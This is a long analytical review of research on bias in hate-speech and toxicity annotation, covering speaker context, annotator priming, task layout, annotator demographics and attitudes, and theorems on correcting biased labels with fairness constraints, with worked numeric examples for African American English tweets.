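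Chance and colleagues avoided the problem with the definition in their 2026 study of reclaimed slurs. They asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators whether they would want a moderation system to report a tweet as hate speech, once supposing that its author belonged to the group the slur targets and once supposing that the author did not. There were 100 tweets for each of three slurs. Annotators tended to report fewer tweets when they supposed the author was a group member for the n-word and the f-word, but not for the b-word, which people of all kinds now use casually. They were more likely to change their decision based on the author when a tweet used the slur with pride, and they judged derogatory tweets much the same whoever the author was. With six to nine annotators per slur, none of these patterns in changed decisions was statistically significant.

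The study also suggests whether an automated system scores tweets as if group members or outsiders had written them. For each tweet, Chance's team took the difference between Perspective API's score for attacks on identity and the share of annotators who would report the tweet. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators supposed the author was Black and 0.14 when they supposed the author was not. Perspective therefore scored these tweets roughly as Black annotators would if a non-Black person had written them. For the f-word, the two differences were almost equal (0.31 and 0.30), and for the b-word, the score was slightly closer to the judgments about authors from the targeted group.

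Speaker effects also occur with remarks that contain no slurs. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, give the example of "your English is very good", which can be an insult from a white man to a non-white colleague but a compliment from a language teacher to a student. They took about 1,000 remarks from a collection of everyday slights and had GPT-3.5 write an offensive and a harmless setting for each. It failed to find a harmless setting for only 18. Human annotators then rated the remarks in both settings, and the team kept the 344 pairs of remark and setting on which all three annotators agreed. The team designed the settings to reverse the verdict, and varied the listener and the occasion along with the speaker. The results show that context can reverse a judgment of offensiveness, but they don't measure how often this happens on a real platform.

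When a text's meaning depends on the speaker in this way, a dataset that lists only the text and one label leaves out necessary information about who is speaking. Two annotators who imagine different authors can both be right, and a majority vote then reflects which author most annotators imagined.

### Has anyone repeated the priming experiment?

As of late 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the 2019 experiment that told annotators a tweet's dialect. The October 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* still cites only that experiment for the effect. This is surprising, since people cite the result often and the experiment would be cheap to repeat.

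*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether knowing who wrote a post helps annotators. In it, 165 native speakers decided whether terms in 4,983 posts about LGBTQ+ topics were reclaimed. The Italian and Spanish data included the posters' profile descriptions, and the English data did not. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English, as one would expect if knowing the poster helps. But the three sets also differ in language, annotators and source, and agreement on the Spanish set, which had the profiles, was closer to English than to Italian. Showing the profiles to half of the annotators of a single set would be a much better test.

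Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, primed annotators to think about themselves instead of the speaker. Their 104 participants labelled posts about immigration, religion or gender, which the researchers had written to sound deniable and contain no slurs. Before labelling, 60 of them read about a local dispute and discussed their own experience of such matters with a chatbot, which turned the conversation into a short first-person account that they could reread as they worked. The other 44 labelled the posts without this preparation.

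This preparation raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12 out of 5 and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%. So priming can raise ratings as well as lower them, depending on whose point of view it brings to mind. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have guessed what result they wanted. They argue that this is unlikely, because pressure towards one answer should have raised agreement, which instead fell from an alpha of 0.11 to 0.07.

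That is a weak argument, because pressure that works on some people and not on others would also spread the ratings out.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* ran a similar experiment on 19 language models, signalling race either by a name or by dialect. Dialect shifted the models' labels much more uniformly than names did.

### The layout of the task

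Sap's team didn't train a classifier on the primed labels, so their experiment can't show whether a change in how people label carries through to a model. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Annotation Sensitivity* with a much blander change, to the screen layout. They randomly assigned 917 US annotators to one of five layouts to label 3,000 tweets from the Davidson dataset. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

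| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, possibly because annotators ticked one box and moved on. Kern's team suspects this design is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, used each label more when it came in the first round, possibly because they were tired or bored by the second. Order had an even larger effect in an earlier experiment by Beck and co-workers (2022), where annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech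 when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Kern's team then trained BERT models on the labels from each layout. The models' predictions differed, with agreement on offensive language ranging from an alpha of 0.68 to 0.90 between pairs of layouts. Their accuracy differed less. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on flagged and unflagged tweets) ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others.

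No two groups of annotators used the same layout, so some of the disagreement between layouts is what any two sets of three annotators would produce. A layout adds no label bias if it raises every dialect's labels equally. Kern's team didn't separate the results by dialect, so whether any of these layouts widens the gap between AAE and other tweets remains untested.

Rearranging the questions moved the share of offensive labels by up to 7 points, while race priming moved "yes" answers to the "anyone" question by 12. The comparison is rough because the tweets and questions differ. Still, some of the 12-point change could come from the longer page and extra box to tick that primed workers were given. Kern and colleagues recommend varying the layout within a dataset so that its labels don't depend on a single design.

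## Surveys of annotators' identities and beliefs

A dataset's makers could hire different annotators instead of telling the existing ones more about the speaker. That would help with AAE only if some kinds of people label it differently from others. The main evidence comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), for which Sap and colleagues ran two surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In the survey with the smaller set of posts, each of the 641 US workers rated all 15. Five posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were racist towards Black people but contained no swear words. Five were tweets in AAE, such as one about cutting people off to save the space for somebody better. The other five, including a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swear words that weren't aimed at anyone. Workers rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how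 racist it was. The researchers averaged the two offensiveness ratings into one score.

The workers then filled in seven attitude scales. The scale for racist beliefs has five statements, one of which is that discrimination against racial minorities "is no longer a problem in the United States". The traditionalism scale asks about obedience, self-restraint, customs and respect for elders, and the language purism scale asks whether there is such a thing as "good proper English". The others cover free speech, the harm of hate speech, empathy and altruism. These are the correlations with the ratings, with a dash where the result was not significant:

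| Annotator measure | Anti-Black, offensive | Anti-Black, racist | AAE, offensive | AAE, racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | – | 0.09 |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | – | 0.08 (near-significant) |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
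| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – | – |
| Language purism | −0.15 | −0.17 | – | – |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in the ratings that is associated with the measure. Racist beliefs are associated with 26% of the variation in workers' offensiveness ratings of anti-Black posts and 33% of the variation in their racism ratings. For AAE posts, the only significant correlation is with racism ratings, and it corresponds to less than 1% of their variation.

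Even the correlation of 0.09 is shaky. The researchers had predicted that five characteristics (being white, racist beliefs, conservatism, traditionalism and language purism) would go with higher ratings of AAE. They tested each characteristic against two ratings, and one of the ten tests was significant. They corrected for multiple testing only where they had made no prediction. Among 641 people, a correlation of 0.09 has a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a correction for ten tests.

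The weak results for AAE may partly reflect the choice of posts. The researchers picked AAE tweets without vulgar words, and workers rated them even less offensive than harmless swearing, such as the post about mosquito bites. If nearly everyone gives a post a low rating, there is little variation for beliefs to explain. Most of the problematic tweets in the Davidson and Founta datasets contain swear words.

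White and Black workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, with a gap of 0.14 standard deviations. Only about 83 of the 641 workers were Black, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as a third of a standard deviation. The researchers write that race "did not affect" the ratings, but they can only say that they detected no effect.

### The survey with 571 posts

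The other survey was more like ordinary dataset annotation. It had 173 annotators and 571 posts, of which 270 were in AAE and 113 were anti-Black. Either kind could now contain swear words and slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. To save time, the researchers asked only one question from each attitude scale. The numbers below are regression coefficients, which can be compared with each other but not with the correlations above.

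| Annotator measure | Anti-Black, offensive | Anti-Black, racist | AAE, offensive | AAE, racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.13 | −0.19 | 0.13 (near-significant) | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | – | −0.14 (near-significant) | – | 0.22 |
| Traditionalism | – | – | 0.14 | 0.11 (near-significant) |
| Conservative politics | – | – | 0.14 | 0.21 |

The large contrast between AAE and anti-Black posts is absent from this survey. The coefficients linking racist beliefs to offensiveness ratings are about the same size for both kinds of post but have opposite signs, and only the one for anti-Black posts is statistically significant at the usual threshold. Politics now has a clearer link to ratings of AAE posts than to ratings of anti-Black posts. Conservatives' racism ratings were higher still for AAE posts containing the in-group form of the n-word, with a coefficient of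 0.47. Race and gender had no significant association with anything in this survey.

There is reasonable evidence that conservative annotators rate AAE more harshly, at least when it contains profanity. One result from the 15 posts doesn't fully fit this pattern. Workers on average rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the harmless swearing, and the difference was significant among white and liberal workers but not among Black or conservative ones. The analysis was unplanned, and there were twice as many liberals as conservatives, which makes a difference among liberals easier to detect.

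### Why the association is not a cause

Workers who score high for racist beliefs also differ from the rest in other ways. Scores on the scale correlate at 0.70 with conservative politics and at −0.71 with the belief that hate speech does harm. The researchers tested each measure separately, so we can't tell from their results which of these matters, or whether they all reflect something the researchers didn't ask about, such as how often a person hears AAE.

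Some of the measures also overlap with the ratings. Someone who thinks that discrimination is over will probably see nothing racist in a demand for a white history month, because the scale and the post concern the same opinion. The correlation of −0.57 therefore comes partly from measuring that opinion twice. The AAE posts don't have this overlap, which may be one reason why their correlations are so much smaller.

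Workers answered the attitude questions after reading five racist posts, which may have changed what they were willing to say about race. The researchers also advertised the recruitment survey under varying titles, some mentioning free speech and others hate speech, so the workers who took it may hold stronger views on these subjects than most annotators do.

*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) adds that comparing questionnaires with labels reveals little about how workers decide, or whether they set their own beliefs aside to follow the instructions. This matters because *Annotators with Attitudes* deliberately asked for personal opinions, while the makers of the Davidson and Founta datasets gave workers definitions to apply. A conservative who dislikes AAE might still apply a clear definition fairly.

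Training annotators out of a prejudice will change their labels only if the prejudice causes those labels. For selecting annotators, it is enough that the association between prejudice and labels holds among new annotators, whatever its cause.

### What the abstract and later papers say

According to the study's abstract, conservative annotators and those with high scores for racist beliefs were "more likely to rate AAE as toxic". The survey of 571 posts supports the claim about conservatives. The evidence for the claim about racist beliefs is a correlation of 0.09 with racism ratings in one survey and a near-significant coefficient for offensiveness in the other. Neither survey found a significant association between racist beliefs and how offensive annotators found AAE, but readers can't tell this from the abstract because it uses "toxic" for both racism and offensiveness ratings.

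Later papers leave out more of the detail. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* describes the study as being about how beliefs about race "influence" ratings of AAE, which assumes the link is causal. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) says the study found "significant gender and race differences in rating toxic language". That is true of the five anti-Black posts, which women and Black workers rated about 0.3 standard deviations more offensive, but not of the AAE posts or the swearing.

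*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) states that white annotators may on average be more likely to label AAE as toxic, citing the 2019 priming experiment. That experiment varied what annotators knew about the speaker and did not compare white and Black annotators. The 2022 surveys made that comparison and found no detectable difference.

### Hiring different annotators

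If a dataset's makers replaced average annotators with people one standard deviation lower in racist beliefs, the correlations from the 15 posts suggest that the new annotators would rate anti-Black posts about half a standard deviation more offensive, a large gain in catching racism. They would rate AAE posts 0.09 standard deviations less racist, which hardly anyone would notice after a majority vote. The results for AAE are somewhat more encouraging in the survey of 571 posts, but the coefficients there are small for both kinds of post.

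Hiring more Black annotators has even less support as a remedy for AAE. Race is also only a stand-in for what the makers presumably want, which is knowledge of the dialect, and neither survey analysed whether annotators speak it. *Annotators with Attitudes* itself recommends including AAE speakers, or people who understand that the dialect's markers aren't toxic. (Some later projects have chosen their raters by identity.)

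The absence of a racial gap doesn't mean the labels are unbiased either. Label bias is a gap between the recorded label and the intended one, but these surveys compare annotators with each other. If everyone who reads "I saw his ass yesterday" without context takes "ass" for an insult, annotators of every race will agree on a label that is wrong.

Waseem's 2016 study selected annotators by expertise. Feminist and anti-racist activists and amateurs recruited through a crowdsourcing site labelled the same tweets for racism and sexism. The amateurs were more likely than the activists to label a tweet as hate speech. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, perhaps only because the activists were more consistent, which makes labels easier to learn. The activists differed from the amateurs in politics as well as knowledge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the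 two.

Other studies suggest that an annotator's race affects ratings on some subjects but not others. *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) analysed ratings of 5,188 tweets by 291 annotators. White and non-white annotators' ratings differed significantly on tweets that dealt heavily with particular racially charged topics. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues (2022) found that LGBTQ annotators tended to rate attacks on their own group as more toxic than other annotators did.

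*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared annotators from the group a text targets with annotators from outside it. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and lower ratings to content about Asians. The result for Black people conflicts with the 2022 survey, in which Black annotators were harsher on anti-Black posts. The studies may disagree because they used different texts. All five anti-Black posts in the survey were plainly prejudiced, whereas a broader collection of content about Black people can include texts that outsiders mistake for attacks.

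### Black raters and the use of the scale

Pei and Jurgens collected ratings of ordinary Reddit comments that were not chosen for being about race. They recruited 262 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to match the US population by sex, age and race. Each annotator rated 50 comments for offensiveness on a scale of 1 to 5, from a set of 1,500 that leaned towards borderline cases. Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators, the comparison group, and white annotators rated them 0.10 points lower, a Black–white gap of 0.29 points. Men and women did not differ significantly. Annotators aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did, a gap about as large as the one between Black and white annotators.

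If this holds for toxicity data in general, hiring more Black annotators would raise the number of toxic labels. Pei and Jurgens warn that classifiers trained on white people's labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian readers, which is the opposite of the worry about AAE. Both could be true, since few Reddit comments are in AAE.

But the size of the gap is uncertain. The regression allows for differences between comments but not between individual annotators, so it treats 50 ratings from one strict person as 50 separate pieces of evidence. A sample that matches the population would have had about 35 Black annotators, and a few unusually strict ones could shift the average. Black participants also rated emails as more polite than other participants did. Someone who tends to pick higher numbers would seem stricter when rating offensiveness and more generous when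 rating politeness, so this habit may explain part of the gap.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with the comments' existing scores. The correlation was 0.66 for white annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian ones, from which they infer that mostly white annotators produced the original scores. Group size could explain the difference just as well. Each comment had about nine ratings, of which perhaps six came from white annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. These annotators agreed so little with each other (an alpha of 0.29) that one would expect a correlation of roughly 0.4 for the smaller groups even if race made no difference.

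### How much demographics explain

Two groups can differ on average even when the members of each differ from each other far more. For example, Black workers rated anti-Black posts 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than white workers did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black worker will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white worker about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if race made no difference. Inferring how a particular member behaves from the group's average is called the ecological fallacy.

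*Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Joel Martinez asked Black, Latino and white participants to rate how racist anti-immigrant tweets were. Participants rated each tweet several times so that Martinez could separate lasting disagreement from carelessness. White participants gave lower ratings on average, but the members of each racial group disagreed among themselves as much as the whole sample did. Political ideology and beliefs about race explained part of the disagreement.

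Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether annotators' demographics help a model predict toxicity labels. They used 111,780 labels by 5,002 annotators, and started from a neural network with one language model shared by all annotators and a separate final layer for each. They then added layers shared by everyone in the same group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled the annotators into random groups of the same sizes. For women, the macro F1 score (100 is perfect) was 62.2 without group layers, 62.3 with the real groups and 62.4 with the random ones. The differences were not significant for any group.

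This is weaker evidence against the usefulness of demographics than it may seem. The network had already learned each annotator's habits from an average of about 17 of their labels, so a group layer could only help by adding information missing from those labels. The four attributes were gender, age, education and sexual orientation, and did not include race.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fixed both problems in a follow-up, *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets, including the offensiveness ratings of Pei and Jurgens, for a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They then trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an arbitrary ID number.

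Demographics improved predictions for annotators the model had seen in training, but ID numbers improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics added almost nothing. The gains came from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the dataset. If a dataset has only one Asian woman in her forties with a graduate degree, that description identifies her just as an ID number would. Demographics gave no consistent gain for profiles that many annotators shared.

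This matters for hiring, because a dataset's makers choose annotators before seeing their labels. The result has exceptions. Fleisig and co-workers found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse, and Orlikowski's team can't say why the studies differ. None of the five datasets singles out AAE, and a model that averages over all texts could easily miss a difference that appears only in a few.

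Later work has not settled the matter. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined texts that split annotators into opposing camps, and linked the split to ethnicity in every toxicity dataset it tested except Sap's. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in sexism labels, leaving at most 8% for demographics, although ethnicity was still a significant factor. These results are compatible because most texts are clearly sexist or clearly not, and annotators' backgrounds can matter for the rest.

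*Who and What?* (2026) searched for annotator characteristics whose link to toxicity ratings held up in all three splits of its data. The only two that did were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post and whether they thought a platform should remove it. No demographic characteristic or general attitude did. People who want a post removed unsurprisingly also rate it as toxic, so the result is more informative about how unstable the other associations are than about what drives the ratings.

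Few datasets include enough information about annotators to check whether their identities or beliefs affected their labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that 78 of the hate speech datasets it surveyed, more than half, report nothing about annotators' demographics. Only three report political leanings, the characteristic with the best evidence of a link to ratings of African American English (AAE).

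### Inferring each annotator's rules

In many of these datasets, each annotator sees different texts, so a harsh rating can reflect a harsh annotator or a nasty text. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *DICES Dataset* by having every annotator rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. They recruited 123 US raters, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four racial groups. After dropping 19 for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, they had 104 ratings per conversation instead of the usual three to five.

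The team describes demographics as "proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly". Its figures on agreement within racial groups show that these proxies are hard to interpret. Latino raters agreed with each other most by a standard reliability measure, but white raters did by two other measures, including the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. Each group had only 13 to 25 people, and adding more conversations would not make those people more representative.

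*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to work out what rules each rater followed. A language model first checked each conversation for a long list of features, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. The researchers then fitted a short set of rules to each rater's labels, in the form "unsafe if it contains A and B, or C and D", and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

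Raters disagreed with the experts in three ways. Some misunderstood the task and called a conversation unsafe because the user behaved badly, even though the chatbot answered safely. Others thought it unsafe for the chatbot to dodge a harmful remark without objecting to it. A third group objected when the chatbot asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions settled only the first of these disagreements.

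Groups of raters also differed. In one conversation, the user insists that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds kindly and moves on to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim a causal link between demographics and these rules, and they acknowledge that the method shows what annotators disagree about "but not why".

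The fitted rules are approximate. The abstract reports accuracy above 80% on labels produced by language models, but the detailed results range from 71% to 83%. The researchers also fitted rules to all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo's team had dropped, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may come from people who weren't reading carefully.

Nobody seems to have applied the method to AAE, where it could be useful. Three annotators might all mark "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive, one because they skimmed it, one because they think the definition covers any swear word, and one because they look down on the dialect. Better quality control would address the first problem, and a clearer definition would address the second. Only the third is a reason to hire someone else. A survey of annotators' race and politics can't show which reason applies to whom, but their labels on a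 few hundred other tweets might.

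## What can be learned from biased labels in theory

Developers usually can't relabel their data with new annotators, so they want to correct for bias in the existing labels by changing how they train the classifier. Several theorems show when this is possible, but nearly all rest on a strong assumption about which texts annotators mislabel.

### Why training copies the bias

A classifier gives the same score to texts it cannot distinguish. The average of −log p(recorded label | text) over those texts is lowest when the score equals the share labeled toxic. Suppose annotators marked 60 of 100 harmless tweets that the classifier cannot distinguish as toxic. The score that minimizes the average is then 0.6, and more data of the same kind would only estimate that share more precisely. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes the result as a classifier that inherits the unfair patterns in its data.

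The cut-off can then exaggerate the bias or hide it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags all 100 tweets, although annotators flagged only 60. If they had flagged 40, it would flag none.

Majority voting has a similar effect before training starts. If each of five annotators independently flags 60% of harmless AAE tweets and 40% of harmless white-aligned ones, their majority vote will flag 68% and 32%, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 37. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz et al., 2026) derives an upper limit for such gaps, which is 43 points in this example, and calls majority voting a "bias accumulator" in small crowds that share a bias.

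They also prove that the gap approaches the gap in the true labels as the crowd grows, provided that reliable annotators sufficiently outweigh unreliable ones on each group's texts. This condition fails here because each annotator is wrong about most harmless AAE tweets. A crowd of 101 would mislabel about 98% of them.

### A model with random flips

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether a fairness rule added to training could undo this kind of damage. They had loans and college admissions in mind, where biased records deny some people a favourable label. In toxicity detection the favourable label is "non-toxic", so let the smaller, disadvantaged group be AAE tweets and the larger one white-aligned tweets. Their model then has four main quantities:

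- r is the share of the data that is in AAE.
- p is the share of tweets that the ideal classifier clears, which is the same in both dialects. (The ideal classifier is the most accurate one possible, judged by intended labels.)
- η is how often the intended label differs from the ideal classifier's verdict, since the text doesn't settle every case.
- ν is the chance that a non-toxic AAE tweet gets a toxic label.

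In this setting, annotators' only mistake is labeling some non-toxic AAE tweets as toxic. Every non-toxic AAE tweet has the same chance of being mislabeled, whatever words it contains. The developer has unlimited data, knows each tweet's dialect and can apply a different rule to each dialect.

Take η = 0.1, ν = 0.5 and p = 0.5, and consider 200 AAE tweets.

| AAE tweets | Number | Non-toxic by intended label | Non-toxic by recorded label |
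|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal classifier clears | 100 | 90 | 45 |
| Ideal classifier flags | 100 | 10 | 5 |

Of the 100 tweets that the classifier should clear, 55 are labeled toxic. A classifier trained in the ordinary way therefore flags all 100, along with the other 100, and every AAE speaker's post is removed. With this η, that happens as soon as ν exceeds 44%.

### What the fairness rules do

Blum and Stangl's remedy is to minimise error on the recorded labels while requiring Equal Opportunity: people who deserve the favourable label must be equally likely to get it in both groups. In toxicity detection, this means equal false positive rates.

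The developer can only check the rule on recorded labels, but this check is still accurate because the flips are random. The 50 AAE tweets still labeled non-toxic are a random sample of the 100 that are actually non-toxic. The ideal classifier flags 5 of those 50, or 10%, and also flags 10% of non-toxic white-aligned tweets, so it satisfies the rule.

The collapse to flagging all AAE tweets, on the other hand, now requires flagging all white-aligned tweets as well. This lowers the number of recorded errors from 60 to 50 for every 200 AAE tweets but raises it from 20 to 100 for every 200 white-aligned tweets. Flagging everything would reduce the total number of recorded errors only if AAE tweets outnumbered white-aligned ones by more than eight to one.

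The general condition, when flips are the only bias, is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

The first term is the increase in recorded error from wrongly flagging white-aligned tweets, and the second is the increase for AAE tweets, which is negative if flagging them reduces recorded error. With η = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, the condition becomes 0.8(1 − r) − 0.1r > 0, or r < 8/9. Blum and Stangl's Theorem 4.1 has a second inequality, which rules out clearing every tweet, but it always holds in this case.

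To prove the theorem, they show that any pair of rules satisfying Equal Opportunity can be changed, without raising recorded error, until it errs in only one direction and by the same amount in both dialects. Recorded error then varies linearly between the ideal classifier and either one that flags everything or one that clears everything. One of these three classifiers must therefore have the lowest recorded error, and the two inequalities ensure that it is the ideal one.

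The theorem implies that if a quarter of the data is in AAE and η = 0.1, training recovers the ideal classifier even when annotators mislabel nine in ten harmless AAE tweets.

A stricter rule, Equalized Odds, does worse because it also requires the classifier to catch the same share of toxic tweets in each dialect. Annotators labeled 150 of the 200 AAE tweets toxic, and the ideal classifier classifies 55 of those as non-toxic. It therefore appears to miss 37% of toxic AAE tweets but only 10% of toxic white-aligned tweets, so the rule excludes it because of the annotators' mistakes.

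Demographic Parity requires equal flag rates. Blum and Stangl say that it fails, but their worked counterexample is about missing data. If half of the non-toxic AAE tweets never enter the dataset, the ideal classifier clears a third of the remaining AAE tweets and half of the white-aligned ones, which violates Demographic Parity. When annotators only flip labels, the tweets are unchanged, so the ideal classifier flags the same share of each dialect.

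*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) gives the exact condition under which Demographic Parity works. When flipped labels are the only bias, this condition simplifies to the same inequality as for Equal Opportunity.

### Why random flips are easy to undo

Sharma and Deshpande's proof also gives a simpler explanation of the result. A random flip multiplies each AAE tweet's probability of a non-toxic label by 1 − ν. With ν = 0.5, a tweet that is 90% likely to be harmless has a 45% chance of a non-toxic label, and one that is 10% likely to be harmless has a 5% chance. These probabilities are all too low, but the order of the tweets is still right. The developer only has to move the cut-off for AAE and can use the fairness rule to work out by how much.

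They show that Blum and Stangl's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let η vary from text to text, as long as it stays below a fixed limit that is less than one half. For data of any shape, they prove a weaker result about classifiers that may decline to judge doubtful texts, assuming that the best such classifier already satisfies Equal Opportunity. In all these results, the flip rate is still the same for every non-toxic text in the group.

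Weighting the data can achieve the same thing. In the worked case, 25% of AAE tweets are labeled non-toxic, compared with 50% of white-aligned tweets. Counting each AAE tweet labeled non-toxic three times makes the proportions equal. Among the AAE tweets that the classifier should classify as non-toxic, the 45 non-toxic labels then count as 135, against 55 toxic labels, so the trained classifier classifies these tweets correctly.

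Whether this method works depends on why the proportions differ. Blum and Stangl describe a dataset in which annotators flip half of the non-toxic labels, while two-thirds of the group's toxic examples are missing. The two errors cancel out in the recorded proportions, which look normal, so weighting changes nothing.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, derived weights from a different model of the annotator. They assume that the intended labels satisfy a fairness rule, such as equal toxic rates, and that the recorded labels are as close to the intended ones as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It follows that

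recorded probability ∝ intended probability × exp(−λc),

where c expresses the fairness rule and λ the strength of the bias. For equal toxic rates, the bias multiplies the odds of a toxic label by one constant for each group, so once again the order within a group stays intact.

Their algorithm trains a classifier, measures how far it breaks the rule, adjusts the weights and trains again. They prove that with the right weights, training on the recorded labels is equivalent to training on a somewhat different mix of texts with the intended labels.

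They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training reached 88.18% accuracy on correct test labels, their method reached 96.16%, and training on the original labels reached 97.85%. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy. However, the researchers gave it the correct share of 2s, 10%, and they had changed labels regardless of what the images looked like. A developer with a toxicity dataset knows neither the correct share of toxic comments nor whether the labeling mistakes are random.

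### Unequal samples

Blum and Stangl's theorem, like Sap and colleagues' audit, assumes that neither dialect is more toxic than the other, an assumption that is doubtful for a dataset built by searching for slurs.

Suppose the ideal classifier labels 50% of the white-aligned tweets in a dataset as non-toxic but only 20% of the AAE tweets, with η still at 0.1. Even with perfect labels, its false positive rate would be 10% for white-aligned tweets and 31% for AAE tweets, so Equal Opportunity would exclude it.

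This wouldn't happen if a dataset's makers left out harmless AAE tweets at random, because the remaining ones would still be a fair sample. Theorem 4.1 covers that case. But a keyword search selects tweets by their words.

### When mistakes follow the words

Annotators probably don't flip labels at random either. They can misread "I saw his ass yesterday" because of the word "ass", but may have no trouble with another harmless tweet in AAE.

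A hypothetical dataset has 100 AAE tweets and 100 white-aligned tweets, and half of each group is toxic. Thirty of the harmless AAE tweets contain a dialect marker, and annotators label all 30 toxic. They label the other 170 tweets correctly.

A classifier that copies the labels perfectly flags none of the 20 AAE tweets labeled non-toxic. Its false positive rate according to the labels is zero for both AAE and white-aligned tweets, but its actual false positive rate for AAE is 60%. It still satisfies both Equal Opportunity and Equalized Odds, because both are computed from the labels. No other classifier has a lower error on those labels, so training with either rule returns this one.

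Only Demographic Parity detects a problem, because the classifier flags 80% of AAE tweets and 50% of white-aligned ones. To lower the AAE rate to 50%, it must clear 30 of the 80 AAE tweets it flagged. The labels provide no evidence about which 30, since all 80 are marked toxic.

| Classifier | Harmless AAE flagged | Toxic AAE cleared | Disagreements with recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 60% | 0% | 0 |
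| Clears the 30 marker tweets | 0% | 0% | 30 |
| Clears 30 of the 80 at random | 37.5% | 37.5% | 30 |
| Clears 30 toxic tweets | 60% | 60% | 30 |

The last three classifiers satisfy Demographic Parity equally well and have the same recorded error, although one of them makes no actual mistakes. Random clearing lowers the false positive rate, but it makes 37.5 mistakes on average, compared with 30 for the classifier that copied the labels.

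A real classifier would first clear the tweets with the lowest toxicity scores, rather than choose at random. A marker that always comes with a toxic label pushes scores up, so the classifier could clear the harmless tweets that contain the marker last.

The example is extreme because annotators get every marker tweet wrong. Suppose instead that they label 3 of the 30 correctly and never miss a toxic tweet. The marker tweets then score about 0.9 and the toxic ones about 1, so lowering the flag rate would correctly clear the wrongly labeled marker tweets first. But if annotators also miss a fifth of some subtle kind of abuse, that abuse scores 0.8 and the classifier clears it before the marker tweets.

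Equal Opportunity would still do badly in the milder version. A classifier that flags all the marker tweets now has a recorded false positive rate of 3 in 23, or 13%, for AAE. To equalise the rates, training could make the classifier stop flagging the 30 marker tweets, which would add 24 recorded errors, or start flagging six or seven harmless white-aligned tweets, which would add six or seven. The second option adds fewer errors, so the rule would make white-aligned users worse off without helping AAE speakers.

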